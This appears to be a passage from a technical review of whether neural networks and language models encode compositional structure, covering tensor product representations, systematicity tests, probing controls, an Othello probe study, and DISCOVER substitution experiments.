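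The structure of the representations must also affect what the network computes. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that a system could have fully structured thoughts and still move from one to the next by association alone, in which case the structure would have no effect.

### Whether the parts must be present in the whole

Fodor and Pylyshyn set two conditions for what they called a classical architecture. Complex representations must be built from simple ones, with meanings that depend on the parts and their arrangement. Operations on the representations must also respond to that arrangement. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), describes the dilemma this posed for connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. A network that met the conditions would merely implement a classical system, and one that didn't could not explain why thought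 is systematic.

Smolensky answered with tensor products, a code with structure that was not classical. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with a stricter requirement, that a classical constituent must be present whenever the whole is. For example, the word "cats" is physically part of the written sentence "cats chase dogs". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* notes that parts can also follow one another in time, as in speech. In a TPR, only the sum is present. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" in the earlier example has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It equals both cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object and (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), and the matrix doesn't show which sum produced it. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that tensor products can at most represent structure without having it. They also argued that absent constituents can't cause anything, so no operation could respond to them.

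The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways to build a whole from parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains the parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. A tensor product representation (TPR) with linearly independent role vectors is functionally compositional.

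Chalmers made two further replies in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990). One was that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would rule out compositional meaning in every network, even one that implements a classical system, which everyone agrees would have it. They began with a network that had one unit per concept, showed that it lacked compositional meaning, and held that spreading each concept over many units would make no difference.

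The other reply was an experiment by Chalmers. He thought it uninteresting that a network could extract the original words from a compressed code, because a system that always did this before operating on the code would be an ordinary symbol processor. So he trained one network to compress sentences such as "John love Michael" into vectors, and another to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive. He reported that the second network could do this without extracting the words. This is evidence against the claim that operations can respond only to constituents that are literally present.

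Aydede thinks both sides gave concatenation too much importance. If a network meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions, it has a language of thought, however it stores the parts.

Another reason to drop the demand for literal presence is that the verdict can depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). The TPR for "cats chase dogs", written out column by column, is then (1, 0, 0, 1), with cats in the first half and dogs in the second, so it is concatenative. Replacing the two halves with their sum and their difference gives (1, 1, 1, −1), in which neither half is cats or dogs. But adding the new halves and dividing by two still gives cats, and a later layer that starts with a matrix multiplication can absorb this step into its weights. Such a layer can produce the same output from either code, even though only the first code meets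 Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement.

Networks can meet the strict requirement, but doing so takes many neurons. Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, examine LISA, a model of analogical reasoning with separate groups of neurons for words, words in roles and whole propositions. With 4,000 nouns and 2,000 two-place verbs, LISA would need 16 million groups for nouns in roles and 32 billion for propositions, while the human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Stewart and Eliasmith prefer vector-symbolic codes, some of which fail the classical requirement and lose information when they combine parts, but still support compositional behaviour.

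### How the codes compare

| Code | Keeps the two sentences apart | Reuses a word's code across roles | Contains each word as a separate part | Has a general rule for finding a role's filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code per sentence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bag of one-place features | No | Yes | Only if each word has its own unit | No |
| Pair features | Yes | No | No, only words already tied to roles | No, training must cover each pair |
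| Matrix binding | Yes | Yes | Only if each role has its own block | Yes, if the slots are separable |
| TPR | Yes | Yes | Only if each role has its own block | Yes, exactly if the role vectors are independent |
| Holographic code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, approximately |
| Pointers | Yes, across several tokens | Yes | Yes, at the word's own token | Yes, by following the pointer |

The table leaves out exploitation because it depends on the later layers. The table also assumes that the pair vectors are arbitrary. If they followed a simple rule, the code would amount to matrix binding or a TPR.

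### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Some researchers judge whether a network's representations are structured by how it handles new sentences. In 1994, Robert Hadley divided this ability, called systematicity, into three levels, which Vegner and colleagues use to classify tests of neural networks. A weakly systematic network can handle a new sentence if every word appeared in the same position in training. For example, after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic network can do the same with sentences that contain other clauses. A strongly systematic network can handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training.

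Pair features are enough for weak systematicity because the network in this example has already learned Mary-as-subject and John-as-object. Strong systematicity requires a representation of a word-role pair that never occurred in training, which systematic binding can provide.

A test can be easier than it looks. SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands, requires networks to translate phrases such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. One version withholds up to 99% of the commands from training. But even with 98% withheld, the test commands without "and" appeared in the training data an average of eight times, so Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version tests only weak systematicity. A harder version requires the network to interpret "run twice and jump" when "run" appeared in training only by itself. This comes closer to testing strong systematicity,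 but other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks can solve SCAN without structured representations.

Vegner and colleagues separate behavioural systematicity from representational systematicity, which was the subject of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. If a task doesn't require systematicity, neither success nor failure reveals much about a network's representations. If the task does require it and the network succeeds, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations are systematic, but confirming this requires examining the representations themselves. A network that succeeded without systematic representations would refute their argument. Failure on such a task doesn't show that a network lacks systematic representations, because one part of the network may have them while another part can't use them, as may be the case in CLIP.

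### Two views of transformers

Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that language models represent structure without using structured representations. A picture of a graph can contain the same information as a graph in a computer program, but only the program's graph supports operations such as adding an edge. Klein therefore defines a format by its operations and what they guarantee. For example, a pair is anything with one operation that returns its first item and another that returns its second.

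Apart from masking, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones, a transformer's operations ignore the order of its token vectors unless the vectors themselves encode it. Masking puts the tokens in sequence, but it also hinders parsing. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". Only the later words show whether "fish" is a verb or a noun, and by then the vector at "fish" is fixed. Klein concludes that these models have at most the structure of a list, which falls short of the trees and graphs that human language seems to need.

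Klein acknowledges a gap in this argument. The vector at a later token could hold the whole structure up to that point, although Klein sees no obvious mechanism that would build it. The binding codes, however, would build such a vector, and attention heads already do something close to matrix binding. Dawlah and colleagues' probe succeeds at the end of the sentence, which shows that the information reaches a later token, though not that it has structure there. A TPR with independent roles would even satisfy Klein's definition of a pair. So the argument counts against structure spread across the list of token vectors more than against structure inside one of them. Klein archived the paper as an unfinished draft in August 2025 but stood by its general argument.

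In a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière defended the opposite view, that networks can compute over representations with constituent structure without being classical. He argued that attention performs a fuzzy kind of variable binding that combines distributed vectors instead of joining discrete symbols, so networks can escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. His earlier *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022) also relaxes the principle of compositionality, so that the parts and their arrangement need only partly determine the meaning of some expressions. McCoy and colleagues take a related "limitivist" position, on which symbolic descriptions are approximately true of networks. Millière and Klein disagree partly about a factual question, whether attention builds codes from which later layers can recover the parts.

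### Knowledge without an explicit code

A network may also follow a rule without encoding it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program can move its knights correctly without storing a statement of how knights move. If it did look up a statement, it would still need a way to apply it. That might require a second statement, but at some point the system must be built to act correctly without consulting another.

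A language model's knowledge that English subjects usually come before their verbs could be tacit in this way. It might consist of many small effects of the weights, with no direction in activation space that represents the rule. A search for such a direction would then find nothing, even if the model's grammar were perfect.

Who chased whom changes from sentence to sentence while the weights stay the same, so any network that answers correctly must carry this information in its activations. But a transformer can leave the information spread over the vectors of several tokens and work out the answer only when a later word requires it, without ever forming a single representation of the whole event. The networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to reverse lists had to pass everything through one vector. Failing to find roles in a single vector would therefore be more surprising in those networks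 than in a transformer language model.

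## Evidence from probes that read structure out of activations

Researchers can test whether an activation vector records who chased whom by training a probe to read that information out. If the probe identifies the subject correctly almost every time, the vector probably carries that information. But a probe can also score well because of what it learned in its own training, and even an accurate probe provides little evidence about whether the vector has parts.

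### How a probe's form sets what it can find

To train a probe to identify the subject of a sentence, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, saves an activation vector for each sentence and labels the vector with that sentence's subject. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's, to raise the score of the correct label. The researcher then measures how often the top-scoring label is right on sentences not used in training, and compares this accuracy with that of guessing.

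Each kind of probe assumes something about how activations encode structure. A linear probe, *Ah* + *b*, assumes that every label has its own direction. A bilinear probe computes *h*ᵢᵀ*Ah*ⱼ from the vectors of two tokens and assumes that one fixed matrix links related words, as it would if the network bound them with pointers or shared labels. A probe with a hidden layer assumes much less, so it can compute more of the structure itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post by John Hewitt, points out that a probe can only test whether a network encodes something in a form that this probe can extract.

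The post describes a well-known probe for syntax trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" stands next to "was", but it is four links away in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix *B* that turns such tree distances into distances between word vectors:

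links between words *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Squared distance can equal the number of links between two words in a tree. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between the ends of a four-link path is 4, by Pythagoras' theorem. To recover a tree, one connects all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. A second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree, which gives the links a direction.

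Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, but not for their baselines, one of which gave each word a vector that ignored the rest of the sentence. According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, the distance probe recovered 79.8% of the links from a middle layer of the smaller BERT model and 82.5% from the larger one.

These results concern structure spread over the vectors of many words. They also don't show whether the activations encode who did what. In both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", each noun is one link from the verb and two from the other noun, so the distance probe could predict every distance correctly without distinguishing the subject from the object.

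### Controls

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. If "dog" drew label 17, every "dog" in the data had label 17. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo's first layer, using two real tasks, naming each word's part of speech and finding the word it depends on.

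| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probes with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the real tasks, but they learned random labels about as well as real ones. Restricting the linear probe to a matrix of rank 10 reduced its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered its accuracy on random labels to 64.0%.

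Two criticisms cast doubt on treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table from words to their random labels solves the control task without learning any weights, so the task largely measures how easily a probe can identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same vectors.

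Another control is a network with random weights. Even without training, it mixes its input in regular ways, so a probe may find the words and their order in its activations. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used this control in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, but instead of training a conventional probe, they measured whether sentences with similar syntax trees also had similar vectors. By this measure, BERT and another trained model encoded substantially more syntax than random models or bags of words.

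A probe for roles needs further precautions. If "lawyer" is usually the subject in the training sentences, a probe can predict the subject from the word alone, so each noun should fill both roles equally often. Testing on words absent from the probe's training data is stricter, because the probe can't have memorised them. If a researcher claims that the information lies in one part of the activation space, they should compare that part with a random part of the same dimension, as Dawlah and colleagues did.

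### Why a perfect fit is cheap

The random-label results are less surprising in light of a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Take *N* vectors of *d* numbers each and give every vector one of two labels. There are 2ᴺ ways to do this. If any *d* or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent, a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two labels perfectly in

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d* − 1)]

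of those ways, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem in this form. For four vectors in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. When *N* is no larger than *d*, it gives all of them, and when *N* is twice *d*, exactly half.

In a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, a linear probe can fit any labels for 5,120 sentences, even random ones, if the sentences' activation vectors are linearly independent. Real activations may span fewer dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the function-counting theorem to such data. It shows that the number of examples beyond which a probe cannot fit most labellings depends on how many dimensions the data span, which can be far fewer than the length of the vector.

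Cover's theorem is about fitting the training examples, and a probe that has memorised random labels will fail on new examples. But unseen sentences can reuse noun-role pairs from training. A data set with 300 nouns in two roles has only 600 such pairs, however many sentences it contains. With 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can learn a separate answer for each pair and then score perfectly on thousands of unseen sentences.

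### A tensor product probe for Othello

The small Othello transformer described earlier learned to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts, without being given the board. Linear probes can read the board from the model's activation vectors, each 512 numbers long, with 99% accuracy. A separate probe for each of the 64 squares classifies it as empty, holding the current player's disc or holding the opponent's disc. That makes 192 directions, which look like a list of pair features, one for each possible state of each square.

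Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from shared parts. They trained a probe in the form of a TPR, with squares as roles and colours as fillers. It learns a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each colour and a linear map *M*. To read a board, the probe first uses *M* to turn the activation vector into a table of numbers, the binding matrix *B*. It then scores colour *c* on square *s* as

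score(*s*, *c*) = *r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*_c

and picks the colour with the highest score. The square and colour vectors are the same for every board, and only *B* changes.

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, this probe also reached 99%. It has 56,582 parameters (3,328 in the square vectors, 6 in the colour vectors and 53,248 in *M*), compared with 98,304 for the 192 linear directions. A second version represents each square with a row vector and a column vector. When these vectors have eight numbers each, it has 65,670 parameters.

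The learned vectors reflect the structure of the game. One axis of the colour vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and another separates the two players. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of these were its neighbours on the board, and most of the others shared its row, column or diagonal.

Multiplying out the probe's parts, *r*, *f* and *M*, for one colour on one square gives a single direction in the activation space. With 64 numbers per square, these directions matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly, and with 56 they were still very similar.

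Finally, the researchers edited the model's activations. They chose an occupied square and either changed its disc to the other player's or emptied it, making sure that the new board was legal and allowed different moves. For the TPR probe, they computed the change in *B* from the difference between the two colour vectors, converted it into a change in the activation vector and added that at every layer. They compared the moves the model predicted to be legal with the moves that were legal on the new board. Across 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong moves fell almost to zero, even when they changed several squares at once.

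### Testing the Othello result

With 64 numbers per square and two per colour, a TPR probe can reproduce any set of linear probes, just as a large enough TPR can reproduce any table of pair vectors. Two numbers are enough to choose among three colours because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change which is highest. The researchers make this argument. It also applies to the row-and-column version with eight numbers for each row and column, since 8 × 8 is 64. That version would be evidence of shared structure only if it worked with fewer than eight.

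If two directions per square are enough, the linear probes need 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters rather than 98,304. The TPR probe with 52 numbers per square then has about 14% fewer parameters than the linear probes, and the row-and-column version has no fewer.

Fifty-two numbers per square suffice, but one of the study's own baselines suggests that this means little. The researchers gave each colour on each square a random vector of 512 numbers and encoded boards from real games as sums of 64 such vectors. A TPR probe trained on this code of arbitrary pair features also reached 99%, in a part of the study that used 52 numbers per square. The likely reason is superposition, since 64 vectors in 52 dimensions can be close enough to perpendicular that interference rarely changes the winning colour.

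The TPR probe looks better when compared with compressed versions of the linear probes. The researchers compressed them with truncated singular value decomposition, which makes no use of squares and colours. At about the size of the TPR probe, the compressed probes reached only 85%, and they needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. But at equal size they had rank 80, while the TPR probe's 52 × 2 table allows rank 104. The compression also preserves the probes' weights as closely as possible, which doesn't necessarily preserve their answers. A fairer test would train an ordinary linear probe of rank 104 directly.

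The board-like geometry is the best evidence for shared structure. The number of rows and columns between squares accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors in the Othello model and 24% in the random code, so about half of the apparent geometry could come from the probe and from patterns in real games. For boards with independently random colours, the figure was 3%. The difference between the Othello model and the random code is hard to explain if the model's pair vectors are arbitrary, but it is compatible with pair features that happen to be similar for neighbouring squares, without any separate code for colour.

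The edits show that the directions affect the model's moves, but not that the model builds them from squares and colours, because edits with the ordinary linear probes worked just as well. Lee and colleagues also tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, which makes a low error count easier to reach. They do not claim that the model itself uses separate square and colour components.

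### Who did what to whom

Probes of language models have produced very different results about roles such as giver and receiver. Denning and colleagues compared whole sentence vectors and also tested whether any combination of the numbers in those vectors revealed the roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 grammatical patterns, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each pattern had one version with the giver and receiver swapped.

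The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. They trained it on ten patterns and tested it on the other two, for all 66 choices of test patterns. This is a demanding control because a trick such as looking for the word "by" won't work across all 12 patterns.

Most accuracies were below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best layer was in GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667 for its average accuracy, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which patterns the researchers withheld. For comparison, 70.3% of people rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with opposite roles.

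The form of the probe may explain part of this weakness. Suppose a vector records the giver on a single axis, with +1 for the man and −1 for the woman. Two sentences with the same giver differ by 0 on that axis, and two with opposite givers differ by either +2 or −2. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2, so it would have trouble unless the order of subtraction was consistent. A bilinear probe would avoid this problem because it could multiply the two values. Training a probe to identify the agent directly also avoids it, which may help explain why Dawlah and colleagues' probe was so much more accurate.

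Attention heads gave clearer results. Denning and colleagues could examine them only in BERT, where every word can attend to every other. A classifier using one head's attention weights reached 0.79 on withheld patterns. At this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most patterns, wherever they appeared in the sentence. BERT therefore computes the roles somewhere, even though the classifier detected little information about them in its sentence vector. The study did not alter the head or the vectors, so it can't show which of them BERT's predictions depend on.

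### Adjectives and nouns

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found the opposite mismatch, in which information that seemed to be present in the activations was often missing from the answers. They tested 12 models from four families, using a basic, an instruction-tuned and a larger version from each family. One task was to decide whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Another was to decide whether an adjective still applies in a broader category: a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The last was to distinguish words such as "trenchcoat", which is a coat, from words such as "turncoat", which is not.

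F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, varied widely. On the first task, Llama-2 7B scored 77.97 and its instruction-following version scored 18.01. On the second task, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, which a model would get by always giving the same answer if the two answers were equally common. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, which a model would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time. Some of the best scores may therefore reflect no understanding of adjectives.

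For the first two tasks, the researchers trained linear probes on every fifth layer. The probes beat a random baseline in all the models. Their performance usually peaked in the middle layers and varied much less between versions. Dhar and colleagues concluded that the models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use that information.

The probes don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The first task has 4,481 training examples, and Llama-2 7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions. If the training vectors span all of those dimensions, Cover's formula implies that a linear probe could fit nearly any labelling of the training set. Accuracy on new examples is more informative, but a probe could still beat chance by learning that "alleged" usually blocks the inference and "new" usually doesn't. Ruling that out would require a control task or a test on adjectives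 withheld from training, because a random baseline can't rule it out. The gap between the probes and the models' answers may therefore come partly from what the probes learned. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use what the probes found.

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) proposes separate tests for whether activations contain information about roles and fillers and whether the model uses it. Probes first recover the roles and fillers. Researchers then weaken the role information and check whether the model's reading of the sentence gets worse in the expected way. Copying role information between matched sentences counts as evidence of binding only if it produces a larger improvement than copying the wrong role or shuffled information.

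### Why pair features pass

Even a probe with every control in the studies above can't tell systematic binding from a list of pair features. Suppose a network assigns these arbitrary vectors:

cats-as-subject = (2, 1, 0, 0)

dogs-as-subject = (0, 1, 1, 0)

cats-as-object = (0, 0, 1, 1)

dogs-as-object = (1, 0, 0, 1)

With the verb left out, the vector for "cats chase dogs" is (3, 1, 0, 1) and the vector for "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 2, 1). A linear probe with weights (2, −3, 2, −2) scores the first sentence 1 and the second −1, so the sign of the score correctly identifies the subject. This works because the weights give 1 for cats-as-subject, −1 for dogs-as-subject and 0 for either animal as object. Such weights exist whenever the pair vectors are linearly independent, and thousands of pair vectors can be linearly independent if each has thousands of numbers.

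This probe would work on any new sentence made from the same pairs. It would outperform the same probe on an untrained network, which would not have learned the pairs, and would do well even if every noun filled both roles equally often. Giving the probe the form of a TPR doesn't distinguish the two codes either, since the Othello probe read the random pair code as accurately as it read the model. To distinguish them, researchers have to test the probe on pairs that were missing from its training data.

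## Evidence from replacing activations with an explicit formula

A probe reads one property from an activation vector and ignores the rest. Researchers can also write a formula for the whole vector, replace the real activation with the formula's output, and check whether the network still gives the right answers. If it does, the formula has captured everything in the vector that the network needed for the task.

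### Fitting the formula

The method is DISCOVER (from "dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), and McCoy and colleagues explain it with their list-reversing networks. It replaces the encoder, the half that compresses the list into one vector, and keeps the decoder, the half that writes out the answer. There are four steps:

1. Choose the fillers, here the letters, and a role scheme. If roles count from the left, Q M Z becomes Q in first place, M in second and Z in third.
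2. Run thousands of lists through the encoder and save its vectors.
3. Fit a linearly transformed TPR, *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*, to the saved vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to make the average squared error as small as possible.
4. Take new lists, compute the formula's vector for each one and give it to the decoder. Substitution accuracy is the proportion of lists for which the decoder's entire output is right.

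The decoder keeps the weights it learned with the original encoder, so it can't adapt to the formula's vectors the way a probe adapts to activations. The test shows whether a fixed rule can turn letters and positions into vectors close enough to the real ones for the decoder to use. It doesn't show that anyone could find the letters and positions in the activation, because the formula is given the correct ones.

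McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes on lists of up to six letters. For the list Q M Z C, they assign these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
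| Wickelroles (the two neighbours) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

Under any of these schemes, a letter in a given role must always contribute the same vector. With left-to-right roles, for example, M in second place adds the same vector to the encoding of Q M Z as to the encoding of V M. Most ways of turning lists into vectors don't have this property, so the fit can fail.

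### Digit lists and early sentence encoders

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method and the term "substitution accuracy" in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a running vector. For networks that had learned to repeat a list of digits, bidirectional roles gave a substitution accuracy of 0.99, left-to-right roles 0.87 and right-to-left roles 0.11. For networks that had learned to reverse the list, right-to-left roles scored 0.99 and left-to-right roles 0.06. The method can therefore detect which end of the list a network uses to encode each digit's position.

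Some of the networks processed the digits in a tree instead of a line. When an ordinary encoder fed a tree-shaped decoder, tree positions scored 0.88 as roles and bidirectional roles scored 0.09. When a tree-shaped encoder fed an ordinary decoder, bidirectional roles scored 0.87 and tree positions scored 0.53. The encoding depended mostly on the decoder, the part of the network that used the vector.

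No role scheme worked for networks whose decoder processed the list in both directions. With an ordinary encoder, these networks repeated 95% of lists correctly, so their vectors must have recorded the order of the digits, but the best substitution accuracy was 0.40. The researchers may not have tried the right roles, or the networks may have used a code that no TPR matches. A failed fit can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers supply the roles. (A later version of the method learns them.)

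In the reversing networks, removing *W* reduced substitution accuracy from 0.99 to almost zero, so the networks' vectors match a TPR only after a linear transformation. Substitution accuracy was still 0.82 when the filler vectors were shrunk to three numbers for each of the ten digits. Three numbers per digit are too few to reproduce 60 unrelated vectors exactly, one for each digit in each position, so the fit is some evidence that the network reuses a digit's code across positions. However, the decoder might also produce the right output from rough copies of unrelated vectors.

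The 2018 study also replaced the tensor product with simpler ways of combining a filler and a role. Multiplying their vectors entry by entry worked just as well, scoring 0.99 with about a fifth as many parameters. Circular convolution, the operation in holographic codes, scored 0.96 with right-to-left roles but only 0.07 with bidirectional ones. A good fit with tensor products is therefore weak evidence that the network combines fillers and roles in that particular way.

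McCoy and colleagues then tested four models from 2013 to 2017 that convert a sentence into one vector. These models had no suitable decoder, so they trained classifiers on the real vectors and measured how often the classifiers gave the formula's vectors the same labels as the real ones. On three tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, a bag of words did about as well as any other role scheme. On the fourth, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, structured roles helped some of the models. For SPINN, a model that processes sentences as trees, agreement rose from 0.58 with a bag of words to 0.76 with tree positions.

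The researchers concluded that the four models probably encode a bag of words with some incomplete information about structure. But the classifiers may simply have made little use of word order. A model that ignored word order had already scored well on the fourth task. Substitution can reveal only the structure that affects the output, and sentiment usually depends more on which words a review contains than on their order. The study's analogy tests showed more sensitivity to order. For example, "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know" should hold if roles are positions counted from the left, but not if they are counted from the right. On these tests, all four models were least consistent with a bag of words.

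### Letter lists in four kinds of network

The 2026 study extended the method to other kinds of network. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy lists of letters, reverse them or interleave them. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They used four architectures:

- a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the whole list at once
- a recurrent network
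- a transformer, whose decoder can read a separate vector for each letter
- a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can read only the vector at the first letter

The bottleneck makes a transformer encode the whole list in one vector. In the ordinary transformer, the researchers could approximate each vector using a single letter in a single role, so its results provide little evidence about how a vector combines several letters.

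The study tested five role schemes on ten copies of each network for each task, for a total of 600 fits. Bidirectional roles worked well for every architecture and task. Their average substitution accuracy was above 99% in every case except bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, which averaged 97.3%. For recurrent networks that reversed lists, accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten copies. As in 2018, left-to-right roles generally did better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, while neither worked well for most of the interleaving networks.

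The bag of words failed on all three tasks because they all depend on order. It did much better on networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task where the original order does not matter. Bidirectional roles still did better in most architectures. The networks may have kept some information about order, but a scheme with more roles can also fit better because it is more flexible.

The success of bidirectional roles doesn't show that a network counts from both ends, because a bidirectional formula can mimic a left-to-right one. If the roles (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) have the same vector, for example, they all mean "second from the left". To find out which distinctions a network makes, researchers would have to simplify the formula until it stopped working. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this, since they were looking for any TPR that fitted.

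Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles on every one of these tasks, even though there were 729 wickelroles and only 21 bidirectional roles. McCoy and colleagues cite this as evidence that a good fit doesn't come just from having many adjustable parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, because all role vectors had 20 numbers, which is almost enough to keep 21 roles independent but far too few for 729. Comparing left-to-right with right-to-left roles gives better evidence, because the two schemes have equal numbers of roles and parameters but often very different accuracies.

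These fits had only slightly less freedom than some of the language-model fits. With 20 dimensions each for fillers and roles, *W* has 400 columns, while 26 letters in 21 bidirectional roles make 546 pairs. A code of unrelated pair features might still fit fairly well, so the study also tested the formula on pairs withheld from fitting.

### Full stops in seven language models

To apply DISCOVER to language models, McCoy and colleagues needed a vector that encodes a whole sentence and a decoder that reads it. They used the vector at the full stop and trained a six-layer transformer as the decoder, to reproduce the preceding text from that vector. They did this at five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

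Before fitting, they rescaled each entry of the vectors to have the same average and spread. In many language models, a few entries vary enormously but have little effect on the output, and minimising squared error would mainly fit those entries. The rescaling is linear, so *W*, *b* and the decoder's first layer could absorb it.

Given the real activations, the decoders reproduced every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced more than 85% of the lists of three to five nouns and more than half of the complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". A single wrong word counted as a failure.

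With suitable roles, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the real activations, or better. For the simple sentences, substitution accuracy was perfect when the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists, bidirectional roles worked nearly as well as the real activations and much better than using the preceding noun as each noun's role.

More surprisingly, McCoy and colleagues found that bidirectional roles worked clearly better for complex sentences than syntactic roles, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". This might have been because the decoders had learned to write words in order, so they trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical tree. Bidirectional roles still did best. They concluded that the vector at the full stop mainly encodes word order. Other tokens may hold more of the syntax, which would reconcile this result with Hewitt and Manning's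 discovery of syntactic distances in the vectors of individual words.

These experiments show how information is arranged at the full stop, but not whether the language models use it, because only the added decoder read the formula's vectors.

### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

The study's experiments with GPT-OSS-20B avoid this problem because the language model itself produces the answer. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks:

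- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, such as concluding from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" that no gamblers are polite agents
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning an active sentence into the passive
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

The model's own accuracy was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the rest.

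The researchers fitted a formula for each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors with the formula's output for every token of the problem and the formatting that followed it. They kept the real vectors for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same for every problem. The model then generated its answer with these replacements in place.

The main question about roles was whether each token's vector encodes only that token or the earlier ones too. In "The spy helped the poet", the simplest scheme has the vector at "helped" encode only "helped" as the verb. The most detailed scheme also includes "The" and "spy", and each role combines the earlier word's position with the current word's. "Spy" therefore has the role of subject noun as represented at the verb in the vector at "helped", and a different role in the vector at "poet", so the same word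 can affect different tokens in different ways.

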